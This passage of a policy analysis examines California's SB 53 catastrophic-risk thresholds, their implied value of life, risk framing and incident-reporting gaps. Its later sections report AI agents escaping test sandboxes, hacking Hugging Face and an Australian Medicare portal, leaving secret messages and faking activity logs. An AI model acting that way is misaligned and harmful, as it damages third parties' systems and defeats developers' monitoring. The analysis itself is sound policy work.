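Opponents didn't press the objection that the harm figures were arbitrary. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the definition lacked "clear and objective thresholds", although it contained two numbers. The figure the association called "arbitrary" was a $100 million test of computing costs, which wasn't in the July text. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to vague terms and to the inclusion of risks that older software already posed. On the other side, Anthropic wrote of "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages" without discussing how many casualties or how much damage should qualify. There may be a good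 unpublished reason for choosing 50, but a developer or a court can't use it to interpret the law.

### The implied value of a casualty

If legislators thought harm just above the casualty threshold was as bad as harm just above the dollar threshold, their figures imply a value for each casualty. That value is $10 million if the thresholds are 100 people and $1 billion, and $20 million if they are 50 people and $1 billion.

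Federal agencies already use a figure for this kind of comparison. The US Department of Transportation sets the "value of a statistical life" at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure measures what people will pay to reduce small risks, and it doesn't put a price on any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

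By that measure, $1 billion equals about 70 deaths. The original threshold of 100 deaths was too high by a factor of about 1.4, and 50 is too low by about the same factor, so halving the number didn't bring the two thresholds any closer. That mismatch is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of an AI disaster, and legislators could reasonably want to be stricter about lives than about property, which owners can insure and rebuild. But there is no sign that anyone did this calculation, and 50, 100 and $1 billion are all round numbers of the sort people choose without calculating.

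The comparison gets worse once injuries are included. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, whereas the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) has a separate policy for valuing the prevention of injuries. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death. Then 51 serious injuries are equivalent to about $72 million in damage, and 51 deaths to about $724 million. An accident with either toll is above SB 53's threshold, but a fire that destroys $900 million of property and hurts nobody is below it, even though the fire is worse on this scale.

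Inflation will change the relationship too, because the $1 billion is fixed but the department adjusts its value for prices and real incomes. It raised that value from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025. In 2012, $1 billion would have been equivalent to about 110 deaths. If the value keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach $20 million in about 2035, and California's two thresholds will match. After that, the dollar threshold will be lower.

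### Two complaints about the line

People who call the threshold arbitrary sometimes mean that an accident with 51 victims is hardly worse than one with 50. The same is true of any rule with a number in it. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.081 percent is hardly more dangerous than one at 0.079 percent, but the law still has to set a limit. Raising California's threshold from 50 to 70 would not answer this objection, and removing the number would answer it but make the law less certain.

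A more serious complaint is that nobody derived the number from evidence. Legislators can use studies of how crash risk rises with blood alcohol to rule out a driving limit of 0.8 percent, though not to choose between 0.08 and 0.081 percent. California's legislators published no comparable evidence for their harm threshold, so nobody can say whether the earlier figure of 100 was too high or the current figure of 50 is too low.

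Whether a threshold is set at 50 or 100 victims makes no difference for a pandemic, but it does for a medium-sized accident. In the earlier example of an accident that experts think would harm about 30 people, the chance of more than 50 victims was about one in three, but the chance of more than 100 was only about one in seven.

50 could be a reasonable number even without a derivation. There is a decent argument for setting the threshold well below the harm that worries legislators most. A model that can help someone kill 60 people may soon be followed by one that can help kill thousands, and it would be useful for developers to have started assessing the risk by then. This argument supports a low number, but it doesn't support 50 over 40 or 80.

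### Basing a threshold on expected harm

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work on such thresholds. That year, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for basing thresholds on risk, meaning likelihood and impact together. Under this approach, people decide how much risk they will tolerate, then use a model of the risk to set capability thresholds.

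Measuring risk by expected harm can give very different results from a threshold based on severity alone. Suppose one AI model has a 20 percent chance each year of causing an accident that kills 45 people, and another has a 0.1 percent chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000. Their expected harm is about equal, at 9 deaths a year for the first and 10 for the second. Under SB 53, only the attack can be a catastrophic risk. Yet over ten years, the accident has an 89 percent chance of happening at least once, compared with 1 percent for the attack. A company that owned both models and assessed only the attack would leave out nearly half of the expected deaths.

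A threshold of one expected death a year would cover both the attack and the accident. But the cutoff for expected harm is also arbitrary. If legislators set it at 9.5 expected deaths a year, they would again include the attack and exclude the accident.

Many people would also refuse to treat the two as equal. Ten thousand deaths at once can overwhelm hospitals and destabilize a government in a way that a series of smaller accidents wouldn't. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends mapping the likelihood of bad outcomes against their severity, which allows the tolerable probability to fall as the number of victims rises.

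In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. By that standard, the 1-in-1,000 attack is at least five times too likely. The British death toll is almost the same as California's, but the British threshold also specifies a probability.

Raman and colleagues also recommend leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates and comparing a model's risk with a suitable base case. A legislature could use such a margin to justify a low number. If it wanted to catch every accident with 100 victims and thought forecasts might be half the true number, it could set the threshold at 50. California may have reasoned like this, but nobody wrote it down. Raman and colleagues don't set limits for intolerable outcomes, but they argue for "good, not perfect"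 thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce.

### From a scenario to a benchmark score

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to derive such figures, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They wanted a common minimum for the capability thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are hard to compare because each company uses its own wording and tests.

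For cyberattacks, they begin with scenarios that specify who attacks whom and how. They sort attackers into five tiers, from unskilled criminals to governments. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success, as in the earlier bioweapons calculation, and then by the average harm from a success. They do this with and without AI, and add up the differences across attack types.

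Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on small companies, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm becomes $180 million, so the model adds $80 million a year.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They then estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it through a public interface.

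They compare this with a harm threshold of $1 billion, taken from SB 53. To keep the added harm below that, a company would have to restrict access until the model's exposure to attackers was about 1.5 percent (1 divided by 67.9) of what it would be with public access. It could try to do this by checking customers' identities, monitoring what they do and protecting the model from theft.

The last step is to find a test that a company can run before release. Anterola and colleagues chose a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 got through 16 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview six times. The researchers propose that a model should get stronger safeguards once its rate of finishing is distinguishable from zero, with the amount of computing per attempt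 fixed in advance.

These steps connect a scenario to a test score. The expected-harm calculation helps explain why the test matters, but it doesn't determine the passing score. Anterola and colleagues say their trigger would stand even if the dollar estimates changed, because going from never finishing the attack to sometimes finishing it is an important change in itself.

The choice of how many attempts to run also partly determines how strict their trigger is. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and with the type of interval they use, a single success is always enough. A model with a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt would have about a 10 percent chance of setting off the trigger in 10 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 100.

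They didn't derive the $1 billion either, but took it from the law. They acknowledge that they use it differently, since they compare it with a yearly total while SB 53 applies it to a single incident. About 73 percent of their $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, mostly in attacks far too small to count under SB 53. A model could therefore add much more than $1 billion of harm a year without posing a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

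Legislators can use risk modeling to work out which test scores go with a given amount of harm, but they still have to decide how much harm to tolerate. They would at least have to state that amount as a yearly figure and show the assumptions behind it, so critics could challenge a particular estimate instead of calling the whole number arbitrary.

### When the estimates are uncertain

The usual objection to expected harm is that nobody can estimate it well. Raman and colleagues accept much of this. They write that risk estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

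In the cyber estimate, the 90 percent range for the world's yearly losses runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for what AI adds as their own illustrative guesses. The conclusion that a publicly available model would add more than $1 billion in harm is still fairly robust. The added harm would be about $13.6 billion at the low end of the range. If better defenses stopped all the extra harm from low-skill attacks, $18.25 billion of the central estimate would remain. With both adjustments, the added harm would be about $3.7 billion. But whether it would be safe to release the model to vetted customers depends on the assumptions, because the added harm is below $1 billion in the central case and may be above it if worldwide losses are near the top of the range.

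Risk is much harder to estimate for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If a model doubles the chance of success at the planning stage, the chance that the whole attack succeeds also doubles, but it can stay tiny if the attackers are likely to fail in the laboratory. Researchers can check estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports, but there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks to check against. Anterola and colleagues therefore assign no values to the number of attempts or victims, and conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible threshold this way. They most want expert estimates of how much AI helps with the physical stages, such as obtaining a pathogen and spreading it.

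For AI systems that automate AI research, they abandon expected harm because there is no precedent to model. They instead propose setting the threshold at a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months, which fits the three companies' existing language.

Even in July 2026, a careful attempt produced no number for biological attacks, one of the main dangers SB 53 is meant to address. California's legislators could hardly have derived one a year earlier, which is a better defense of their round figure than any they offered.

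A severity threshold also requires fewer estimates. Suppose experts think the attack that kills 10,000 people has a yearly chance of anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent. The expected harm is then between 1 and 100 deaths a year, so they couldn't use a threshold of 10 expected deaths to decide whether to assess it. With a severity threshold, they only have to agree that the attack would harm more than 50 people. They would be right even if their estimate of the death toll was a hundred times too high.

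This advantage disappears close to the threshold. If the accident with 45 deaths killed 51 people instead, it would then meet the definition, but the expected harm would rise only from 9 to 10.2 deaths a year.

The saving is also smaller under SB 53 than it would be under a pure severity threshold, because a developer still has to judge whether the risk is "material". Legislators could make that easier by keeping the 50-person threshold and adding a probability, as the British regulator did. If they chose 1 in 10,000 a year, for instance, a developer would only have to judge whether the chance was above or below that, which is easier than estimating expected harm. Legislators would have as little evidence for the second number as for the first, but all developers would be using the same one.

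## How the framing of scenarios moves a risk across the line

Even if legislators added a probability to SB 53's figure of 50 people, a developer would still have to express a possible disaster as a number of victims and a likelihood. SB 53 does not specify how to do that. Four choices in particular can move the same risk across the threshold, and an honest assessor could often defend placing it on either side.

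### One incident or thirty

Suppose a model, acting without human supervision, releases malware that shuts down equipment in 30 hospitals, and three patients die in each. An assessor who counts the attack as one incident gets 90 deaths and a catastrophic risk, while one who counts each hospital's failure separately gets 30 incidents of three deaths, none of them close to the threshold.

There are decent reasons for both. One program caused all the deaths, but each hospital had its own network, backups and staff, and better preparation at any one of them would have saved only its own patients. Timing probably matters too. Few people would count an attack that hit all 30 hospitals in one night as separate incidents, but if the model broke into one hospital a week, the last attack would come almost seven months after the first. The July 2025 version of SB 53, which used the phrase "scheme, or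 course of conduct", would have made 90 much easier to defend.

Insurers have fought over the same question. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder argued that two planes hitting two towers were two "occurrences", which would have doubled the payout. Insurers whose policies defined "occurrence" had to pay for only one, but in December 2004 a jury decided that nine insurers whose policies didn't define it had to pay for two.

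An assessor must also decide how far to follow the consequences. If 35 patients die when the equipment stops, and 25 more die over the next month because ambulances have to drive further, the toll is 60 if the assessor includes the later deaths and 35 otherwise. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls such knock-on harms second-order effects and notes that people who write about AI risk often neglect them.

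### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Suppose a chemical attack planned with a model's help kills 60 people, and the same attackers would have killed 15 without that help. The model's help added 45 of those deaths.

SB 53's test is whether the developer's work would "materially contribute to the death of" more than 50 people. If a model contributes to an attack that kills 60, the more natural reading counts all 60 deaths. But the Assembly committee presented the definition as a way to focus on marginal risk, and a developer could cite that to argue for counting only the 45 deaths the model added.

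Measuring added harm is often sensible. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that it shows how much difference a model makes, and that added harm is usually easier to estimate than total risk. But deciding what to compare the model with is difficult. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers variously compare a model with human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, their own previous model, or competitors' models.

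The choice matters more with every release. Suppose the attackers would kill 15 people without AI, and each new model lets them kill 45 more than the last one did:

| Tools the attackers have | Deaths | Added, compared with no AI | Added, compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 | – | – |
| First model | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Second model | 105 | 90 | 45 |
| Third model | 150 | 135 | 45 |

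The second model is well over the threshold when compared with a world without AI. But if each model is compared with whatever came before it, none ever crosses the threshold, even though the attack has become ten times as deadly. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the same warning, and finds that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

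Competitors' models are the most contentious baseline. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred to this baseline in some way: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of these passages are about when a company may relax its own safeguards. OpenAI, for example, said it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable protection, but only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The companies wrote these passages before SB 53 took effect.

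That condition is hard to check. A company may know little about a rival's safeguards, and two poorly protected models can do more harm than one if they reach more people. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance partly because version 3.0 of its framework allowed comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model.

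A company might compare its model with ones that competitors haven't released yet. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with existing tools and proprietary models. A release that only matches what people can already get cheaply elsewhere would then add very little risk. This is reasonable as long as the comparison includes safeguards, because a company can block dangerous requests to a model on its own servers but not to a copy on someone else's computer.

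Under SB 53's exclusion for public information, a developer can't count a rival's chatbot as a public source. But the act doesn't set a baseline for cyberattacks or for help that goes beyond information.

### The shape of the tail

Small accidents are much more common than huge ones, and forecasters often describe this pattern with a power law. Let X be the number of people killed or seriously injured in an incident that harms at least one person. Suppose P(X > x) = x^(−a) for any x of at least 1. The exponent a determines how quickly this probability falls as x rises.

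If a is 1, the chance that an incident harms more than 50 people is 1 in 50. If a is 1.5, the chance is 50^(−1.5), or about 1 in 350. With one incident every ten years, the yearly chance of exceeding the threshold is 1 in 500 in the first case and about 1 in 3,500 in the second. A developer that considers a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 material would therefore assess the risk in the first case and skip it in the second.

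A record of small incidents doesn't settle which exponent is right. Suppose a team fits the curve to 20 past incidents and gets an exponent of 1.25. The 95 percent range for that estimate runs from about 0.7 to 1.8, so the chance of more than 50 victims could be anywhere from about 6 percent to 0.09 percent. Even 100 incidents would leave a range of roughly 1 to 1.5. (A threshold based on expected harm would be even more sensitive, because the average number of victims is 3 when a is 1.5 but has no finite value when a is 1.)

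Experts disagree most about the probability of the most severe outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists in late 2025 to spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity for AI risks in their own areas. The median scores for expected harm clustered around the middle level, "substantial". But the specialists differed sharply on how much probability to give the top level, "catastrophic", which meant harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

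On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of reaching that level within five years if nobody took new precautions. Forecasters in earlier tournaments had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Much of this gap could come from the definitions, since one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. If the exponent is 1, raising the definition from 1 million deaths to 800 million cuts 21 percent to about 0.03 percent. The comparison is rough because the 21 percent also covers financial and social harm.

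Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to their scale could have moved some risks across the 10 percent line they used to compare risks. After a pilot test, they had raised the dollar figure for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage a year. Their results also can't show how likely harm of the size in SB 53 is, because 50 casualties fall inside their "substantial" level, which runs from 1 to 99, and $1 billion in losses falls inside the next level up.

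In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. The experts differed far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than on probabilities. This may simply be because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. But the number of victims is also a quantity, so SB 53's threshold depends on the kind of estimate experts are likely to disagree about most.

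### Too unlikely to foresee

A safety team can't study every disaster it can imagine, so it has to exclude some as too remote. The word "foreseeable" in SB 53 doesn't specify a cutoff.

A developer that borrowed a figure from another industry would have several to choose from. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI developer would drop an attack with a 1-in-50,000 yearly chance if it used the first figure as its cutoff, but would have to assess the same attack if it used the second.

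How a team divides its scenarios can matter as much as the cutoff. Suppose a team considers five pathogens and four ways of spreading each, and estimates that each of the 20 combinations has a 1-in-20,000 chance per year. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, it drops all 20. If it had combined them into a single "biological attack" scenario, the chance would have been about 1 in 1,000, ten times the cutoff.

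Multiplying probabilities can also make a scenario look less likely than it is. If a cyberattack has five independent steps, each with a 1-in-10 chance of success, the whole attack has a 1-in-100,000 chance. But a model that can write good malware can probably also help hide it. If success at one step raises the chance of success at the next to 1 in 2, the attack has about a 1-in-160 chance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current risk models assume independence, though this is rarely justified.

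### Has any developer done this on purpose?

Nobody has published evidence that a developer framed a scenario to keep it below a legal harm threshold.

The closest public dispute was about when a company's own safeguards apply, not about numbers of victims or dollars. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deception and sabotage. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level and the safeguards appeared to be missing. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

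The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would have trouble finding any. Large developers' summaries to the state aren't public, and developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but a scenario that a team dropped at the start might not appear even in the full text.

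However, developers have little reason to cheat at present, because SB 53 doesn't stop them from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. They would be more tempted under a law that let officials block models above the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues found that many French employers understated their workforce. This suggests that companies will misreport a number when it saves them money and they are unlikely to be punished, though the finding isn't evidence about AI developers.

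### The accountants' 5 percent

American accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that finds an error in its past accounts must restate them if the error is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. As a rule of thumb, many companies and auditors treated errors below 5 percent, usually of earnings, as immaterial.

Some companies took advantage of this. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that they were deliberately recording errors within a percentage ceiling and then excusing them as too small to matter, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. The SEC's staff responded in August 1999 with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*, writing that exclusive reliance on 5 percent, or any other number, had "no basis in the accounting literature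 or the law".

The staff still allowed companies to use 5 percent as an initial step. After that, companies had to consider the circumstances, such as whether a small error turned a loss into a profit, hid a missed forecast or an illegal transaction, or increased the managers' bonuses. Under the bulletin, they also had to consider each error separately and then all of them together, so several small errors could add up to a material one. If managers had deliberately kept errors just below a threshold, that was itself a sign that the errors mattered.

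Under the same approach, an assessor applying SB 53 would have to consider the three deaths at each hospital and then all 90 together. The comparison is limited because an accountant can often measure an error after the fact, while an AI developer has to forecast how many people will die. The 5 percent figure was also only a custom, so the SEC's staff could tell companies not to rely on it alone, but California's threshold is in a statute that only the legislature can change.

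The bulletin gave companies a standard instead of a fixed number. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson (2019) studied companies' replies to 108 SEC letters asking about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In about three quarters of the replies, the company admitted that it had misstated at least one period's earnings by 7.9 percent or more. In about half, the figure was at least 23.7 percent. Managers still usually concluded that the errors were immaterial. In about 40 percent of the replies, the company conceded that at least one of the bulletin's other warning signs was present.

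The SEC challenged only about 16 percent of the replies. Acito and colleagues found limited evidence of deliberate manipulation, and most managers were open about large errors. But managers often argued that the error looked large as a percentage because earnings had been unusually low in the period, which is another dispute about a baseline. Acito and colleagues considered 17 to 26 percent of these claims suspect, and the SEC challenged none of them. The sample probably overrepresents difficult cases, because the SEC tended to ask about errors that weren't obviously small.

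If the standard had no number, a company couldn't aim for 49 victims, and a judge deciding whether 90 deaths from one program were serious wouldn't have to count the incidents. But the company could still choose a convenient baseline, tail or cutoff, and this would be easier to get away with because it would need only a plausible argument, not a figure below 50. Much would depend on how closely officials questioned that argument. The SEC can ask a company to explain itself within 10 days and publishes the correspondence after the review, but SB 53 has no comparable routine.

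### Testing three remedies

A state agency could publish common reference scenarios that settle some of the framing choices. For example, it could decide that harm from one piece of malware counts as a single incident however many hospitals it reaches, and that developers must compare their models with a world that has no AI models. Two companies with similar models would then be less likely to reach opposite conclusions just because they framed the attack differently.

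Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, suggest that researchers could share parts of their risk models to make the results easier to compare. Those in cybersecurity could start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. No equivalent exists for biological or chemical weapons, or for loss of control. There is also no agreed test of when a set of scenarios covers enough of the possible dangers. An official list of scenarios would have to be a minimum, because a company could study the list and ignore a new kind of accident that wasn't on it. Fixing the exponent for everyone would make the results consistent, but they could all be wrong in the same way. Jackson and colleagues would rather have several risk models built on different assumptions, because disagreement between them shows which assumptions matter most.

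Outside evaluators could catch a company that had split one attack into 20 unlikely ones if they could see the scenarios it had dropped. SB 53 doesn't require a large developer to hire outside evaluators, only to describe its approach to using them and report how far they were involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Workshop participants wanted developers to build the first version of a risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it, and they thought nobody should both advise a company and audit it. Two careful evaluators with the same 20 incidents could still choose different exponents, such as 1 and 1.5.

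The easiest remedy is to make companies publish their assumptions. A developer would state how it groups incidents, what it compares its model with, how it estimates the chance of very large harms, and how unlikely a scenario must be for it to be excluded. It would also state which conclusions would change under other reasonable assumptions. A reader could then see whether a risk was below the threshold only because the company had used an exponent of 1.5. The attorney general would also have specific claims to check under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, even though the ban has a good-faith exception.

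Detailed attack scenarios could help attackers, so companies would have to keep some of this information private. Jackson and colleagues suggest publishing the general findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. None of the four assumptions reveals how to make a weapon, and companies could publish them without waiting for agreement on which are right.

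## Harms below the line

Some harms are below SB 53's threshold under any reasonable framing, and publishing a developer's assumptions would not help with them. A chatbot may contribute to one person's suicide. Thousands of people may each lose some money to fraud that AI made easier. A model may break into a computer system without doing damage but show that it could do much worse. None of these is legally a catastrophe, though the case for excluding them is stronger for some than for others.

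The case is strongest for harms to single people. Several families have sued chatbot companies over suicides that they blame on the products. Under SB 53, a developer would have to report such a death only if someone had stolen or tampered with the model, or if the developer had lost control of it. When a chatbot encourages a distressed user toward suicide, its developer can normally still retrain it or switch it off, so it would be hard to call this "loss of control". However, families don't need SB 53 to sue, and a separate California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53.

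Small harms that add up are harder to justify leaving out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam that criminals carried out with the help of AI. Forty scams of that size would cost more than $1 billion, but SB 53 counts only the damage from a single incident, so a developer would never have to add them together. Similarly, a model could threaten the lives of hundreds of people in separate ways and at different times without posing a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A developer could study this sort of harm, but it would have to look for patterns in complaints and fraud reports instead of imagining a single disaster.

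Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are the hardest events to justify leaving out of a law about catastrophes, because they are evidence about the disasters the law is meant to prevent.

### What a developer has to report

SB 53's list of critical safety incidents has four items, and the harm threshold matters for only two of them. The list was broader in the July 2025 version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analyzed:

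| Event | July 2025 version | SB 53 as enacted | Does the harm threshold matter now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Reportable | Reportable | Yes, directly |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No |
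| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always reportable | Only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Yes, indirectly |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its September analysis that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" because of opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* lists removing the duty to report code theft among the ways legislators weakened the bill.

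Under the July version, a developer would have had 15 days to tell the state that a thief had copied a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Now it has no duty to report the theft until someone gets hurt. By then the thief, who can run the model without the developer's safeguards, may have had it for months.

The enacted list can also give odd results. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke one person's finger, the developer would have to report it, because any bodily injury is enough. If the model destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, the developer would usually not have to.

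Only the deception item can cover a near miss, because it requires no injury or damage. A false log entry hurts nobody, so the developer has to forecast what the same model might do next and decide whether the deception makes an incident with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage materially more likely.

### Break-ins by AI agents

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) had broken into other organizations' computers during training or testing. California officials have commented publicly on one of the cases.

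KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with the filters that normally stop cyberattacks switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. They did this because they reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

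At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had reported an injury or losses anywhere near $1 billion, so only the deception item could have applied. KQED says the hack didn't qualify because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text excludes only deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

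In late August, after Snow spoke, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. It is debatable whether it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but being able to coordinate an attack and hide the evidence seems to make agents more dangerous. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

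In June, OpenAI's agents also got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that they reached both public and non-public files. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the agency that runs the portal heard nothing from OpenAI until September. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the delay unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor". He said the files held aggregated medical statistics and that nobody's individual data had been accessed. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

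The Medicare breach was probably not reportable under SB 53 either. It caused no known injury or large financial loss, so it could have qualified only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed an increased catastrophic risk. A report to California might not have helped Australia anyway, because SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

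Anthropic's four break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests that a single outside partner built. The Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models gained access to real organizations' systems, and in one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it has notified everyone affected. It found no attempt at concealment, so the deception item probably doesn't apply, and there is no sign of an injury or of losses near $1 billion. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic cases known at the time.

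Requiring developers to report more kinds of incidents would not have been enough to reveal all four break-ins quickly. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth break-in, from January, only in August. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for break-ins has nothing to report.

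### Estimating rare disasters from near misses

A few years of frontier model use without a catastrophe are weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. If catastrophes happen at random, at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4r). That chance stays above 5 percent until r reaches about 0.75, so four years without a catastrophe don't by themselves rule out an average of nearly three every four years.

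Near misses provide more data. An assessor can write the rate of catastrophes as r = m × p, where m is the number of near misses a year and p is the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. The assessor can count m and break p into stages.

Suppose agents break out of their test environments 20 times a year. In 1 case in 10, the agent reaches a system that controls physical equipment. In 1 in 10 of those cases, nobody stops it in time, and 1 in 10 of those failures harms more than 50 people. The expected rate is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 such catastrophes a year, or one every 50 years. After a few years, the assessor can check the first two numbers against experience. The last two are still guesses, but that is better than guessing all four. If breakouts rose to 40 a year and nothing else changed, the estimated risk would double, and developers would know this before anyone was hurt.

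This method can mislead if the near misses are unlike the disasters. Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so a released model may be less likely to do the same. But a released model has many more users and chances to go wrong.

The rate also depends on what the assessor counts as an opportunity for a break-in. Anthropic's first search found 3 break-ins in 141,000 transcripts, or 1 in 47,000. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four break-ins and nothing similar or worse. That rate, about 1 in 120 million, is roughly 2,500 times lower, presumably because most of the added transcripts gave the model little opportunity to break into anything. A state agency would therefore need to know how many opportunities the models had, as well as how often they broke in.

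California will have little of this information. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If break-ins like these don't count as critical safety incidents, an official using the summary to estimate m could get a figure close to zero even after a year in which companies repeatedly disclosed them.

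### Three Mile Island

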